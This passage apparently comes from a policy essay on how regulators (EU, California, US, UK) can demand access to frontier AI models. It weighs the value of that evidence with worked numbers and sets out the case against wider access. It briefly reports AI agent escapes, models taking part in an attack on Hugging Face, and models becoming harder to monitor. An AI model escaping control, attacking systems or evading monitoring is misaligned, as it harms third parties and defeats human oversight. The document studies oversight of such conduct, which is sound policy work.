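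Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had to answer, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

The letters carried the heading "Simple request for information". Article 91 obliges the provider of a general-purpose model to answer such a request, though companies can ignore one about some other AI products. A provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

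In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about the incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had reported this problem in its own system card for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer's self-assessment can give a regulator a reason to demand more.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

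More than three months after its first letters, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond the second step. That may be reasonable for a new office handling answers from dozens of companies, but Anthropic took only about two months to go from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, ask the Commission to move on to evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare, such as their compute use and test results.

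### Does the law cover models that never reach the market?

The Commission's powers apply to the "provider" of a model. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* covers a company that develops a model and places it on the market. Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business counts as making it available there, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. On a strict reading, a model that stays inside the company has no provider, so the powers would not cover Anthropic's Model 2 or the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

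The Act also exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the summer's escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is plausible for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, because they sell other models and must assess those models' systemic risks. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, so the Commission has a firmer basis for asking about Sol than about the research model. The Commission could also ask how an accident with an unreleased model changed the company's assessment of the models it sells.

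Even if the Commission wins this argument, learning about an internal model will be easier than stopping one. The Act defines systemic risk partly by harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which is hard to apply to an agent with no customers. A recall would also have no effect on a model that nobody outside the company has.

### What American and British authorities can demand

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closer to covering internal models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Quarterly summaries could still be too slow. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, and a summary could easily have arrived after the announcement. Developers also write both the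 assessments and the summaries.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a think-tank report on how to put SB 53 into practice, explains that California's law trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. The report argues that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Otherwise, California would mostly be trusting companies without verifying their claims. The report also recommends that California prepare for the full automation of AI research, which would probably happen first inside a company.

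According to Carnegie, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Audits should help with the weakness in California's summaries because someone other than the company would examine the evidence.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would let the government examine models for up to 30 days before release (Executive Order 14409). Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the appropriate time for most evaluations under the EU Code. But companies take part voluntarily, and the White House has kept the framework secret (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

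De Mooy adds that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI did publish an assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, so the instruction may have had exceptions. If American testers find something alarming and keep it secret, other governments can't use it in their outside estimates.

The US government has also acted without giving public reasons. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days during the summer. The government didn't publish its criteria or a way for the company to get its models reinstated, so outsiders can't tell whether it had strong evidence for the order.

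In Britain, AISI still depends on developers' agreement for access. That worked well for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, according to Martino Lena. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic made both decisions itself and could reverse either. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed statutory access in its report *Guardrails for growth*. Hungary has proposed going further in the EU by placing public safety teams inside the companies.

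### How much is better evidence worth?

A regulator can decide whether to act now or ask for more information by comparing the losses that could follow from each choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its outside estimate gives a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm if left unrestricted. Restricting the model would prevent all of this harm but lose 60 units of benefit, whether or not the model is dangerous.

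Leaving the model alone has an expected loss of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100, while restricting it has a loss of 60, so restricting it is better. The regulator can justify acting on the outside estimate, even though the model is probably safe.

Now suppose the regulator could tell for certain from the developer's records whether the model is dangerous. It would then restrict the model only in the 10% of cases where it is dangerous, at an expected cost of 0.10 × 60 = 6. Having the records would save 60 − 6 = 54, which economists call the value of information. The records are worth demanding if getting them costs less than 54.

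If the chance of danger were only 1%, the expected loss from leaving the model alone would be 10, and the regulator should not restrict it. Perfect evidence would reduce the expected loss to 0.6, so the evidence would be worth at most 9.4.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best decision without more evidence | Expected cost | Expected cost with perfect evidence | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
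| 1% | Leave it alone | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 6% | Either | 60 | 3.6 | 56.4 |
| 10% | Restrict | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| 50% | Restrict | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 90% | Restrict | 60 | 54 | 6 |

Evidence is most useful when the estimated risk is 6%, where the two decisions have the same expected loss (60 / 1,000). At 90% it is of little use because the regulator will almost certainly restrict the model anyway.

An outside estimate is usually a range. If the regulator thinks the chance is between 8% and 20%, restricting is better across the whole range, so it can act while it asks for more information. If the range is 2% to 20%, the right decision depends on where the true value falls, and asking first makes more sense.

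Real evidence is imperfect. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a flag raises that chance to 47% and a clean result lowers it to 2.4%, so the regulator would restrict the model only after a flag. The test would flag 17% of such models and miss another 2% that are dangerous. The expected loss is 0.17 × 60 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30.2, compared with 60 without the test, so the test reduces the expected loss by about 30.

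A less sensitive test can be useless. If it flags only 40% of dangerous models, perhaps because the regulator has to test through the filtered public product, a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 6.9%. That is still above the 6% threshold, so the regulator would restrict the model whatever the result. Better access is valuable here because it lets the regulator trust a clean result.

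Waiting for evidence also causes losses. Suppose the harm and the losses from restriction both build up evenly over a year, and perfect evidence takes a month to arrive. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, leaving it unrestricted for that month causes an average loss of 8.3, while restricting it causes a loss of 5. The regulator should restrict it for the month, then decide based on the evidence. Over the year, this causes an average loss of about 10.5, compared with 60 for restricting the model throughout.

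The same arithmetic supports the EU's practice of letting regulators ask questions on almost no evidence. If a request costs the company and the regulator a combined 1, it can be worthwhile even when the chance of danger is 1%, as long as the answers are informative enough. A recall costs far more, so the regulator needs a much better reason to order one.

### The case against wider access

Opponents of wider access worry first about theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, so a copy held by a regulator could, if stolen, create the danger the regulator is trying to assess. But evaluators don't always need a copy. The July regulation lets the Commission work on the machines where the developer hosts the model, and outside experts the Commission appoints must commit to proper security.

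One of the regulation's rules could make theft harder to detect. The Commission can require a developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the test confidential. Otherwise, the developer could learn the questions and train on them. But if someone broke into an evaluator's account, the developer would have fewer records to help it detect the break-in. An independent log that the developer can't read would be a sensible compromise.

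Companies also fear for their trade secrets. If the Commission proposes to fine one company using another's documents, the accused company gets redacted versions, and normally only named outside lawyers and experts see the originals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division for routine reports. Only governments would receive details of how companies build their models, while information about risks and safeguards would go to independent experts and to other developers that also contribute. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate. A description of a training method, for example, may explain why a model is safe and also help a competitor build one.

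A third worry is that regulators couldn't make sense of what they received. Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to have technical competence, secure systems, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. They expect this to take significant time and talent. According to etailment, the Commission would not say which models or versions it will examine in its planned test environments. Experienced people are scarce and change employers. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services.

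A regulator with limited capacity can reasonably ask for less data, but it should still ask for some. For example, to learn how often a filter fails, it can request the test results and a random sample of the transcripts behind them, small enough for a few people to read in a week. It can use the value of information to choose what to request, leaving out records that couldn't change any decision.

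The objection about over-restriction is harder to answer. The public will blame an official who allows a disaster, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when an official restricts a safe model. With more access, officials would see more alarming details and so might restrict too much. De Mooy points out that every Anthropic customer felt this summer's shutdown, and that hospitals, banks and universities now depend on models that a government can switch off without warning. Bloomberg adds that EU action could worsen relations with the US, because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

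Yet a regulator that knows too little can also restrict too much. In the example with a 10% chance of danger, a regulator that acts on the outside estimate alone restricts a safe model nine times out of ten, while one with perfect evidence never does. So the objection is stronger against powers to restrict models easily than against powers to inspect them.

De Mooy suggests three limits on those powers to restrict: a maximum review period, written reasons and a right of appeal. If the period ends without a decision, the developer could release its model. That would protect developers from a slow regulator, but it would reward those that stall. The review period should therefore start only when the regulator has the access it asked for.
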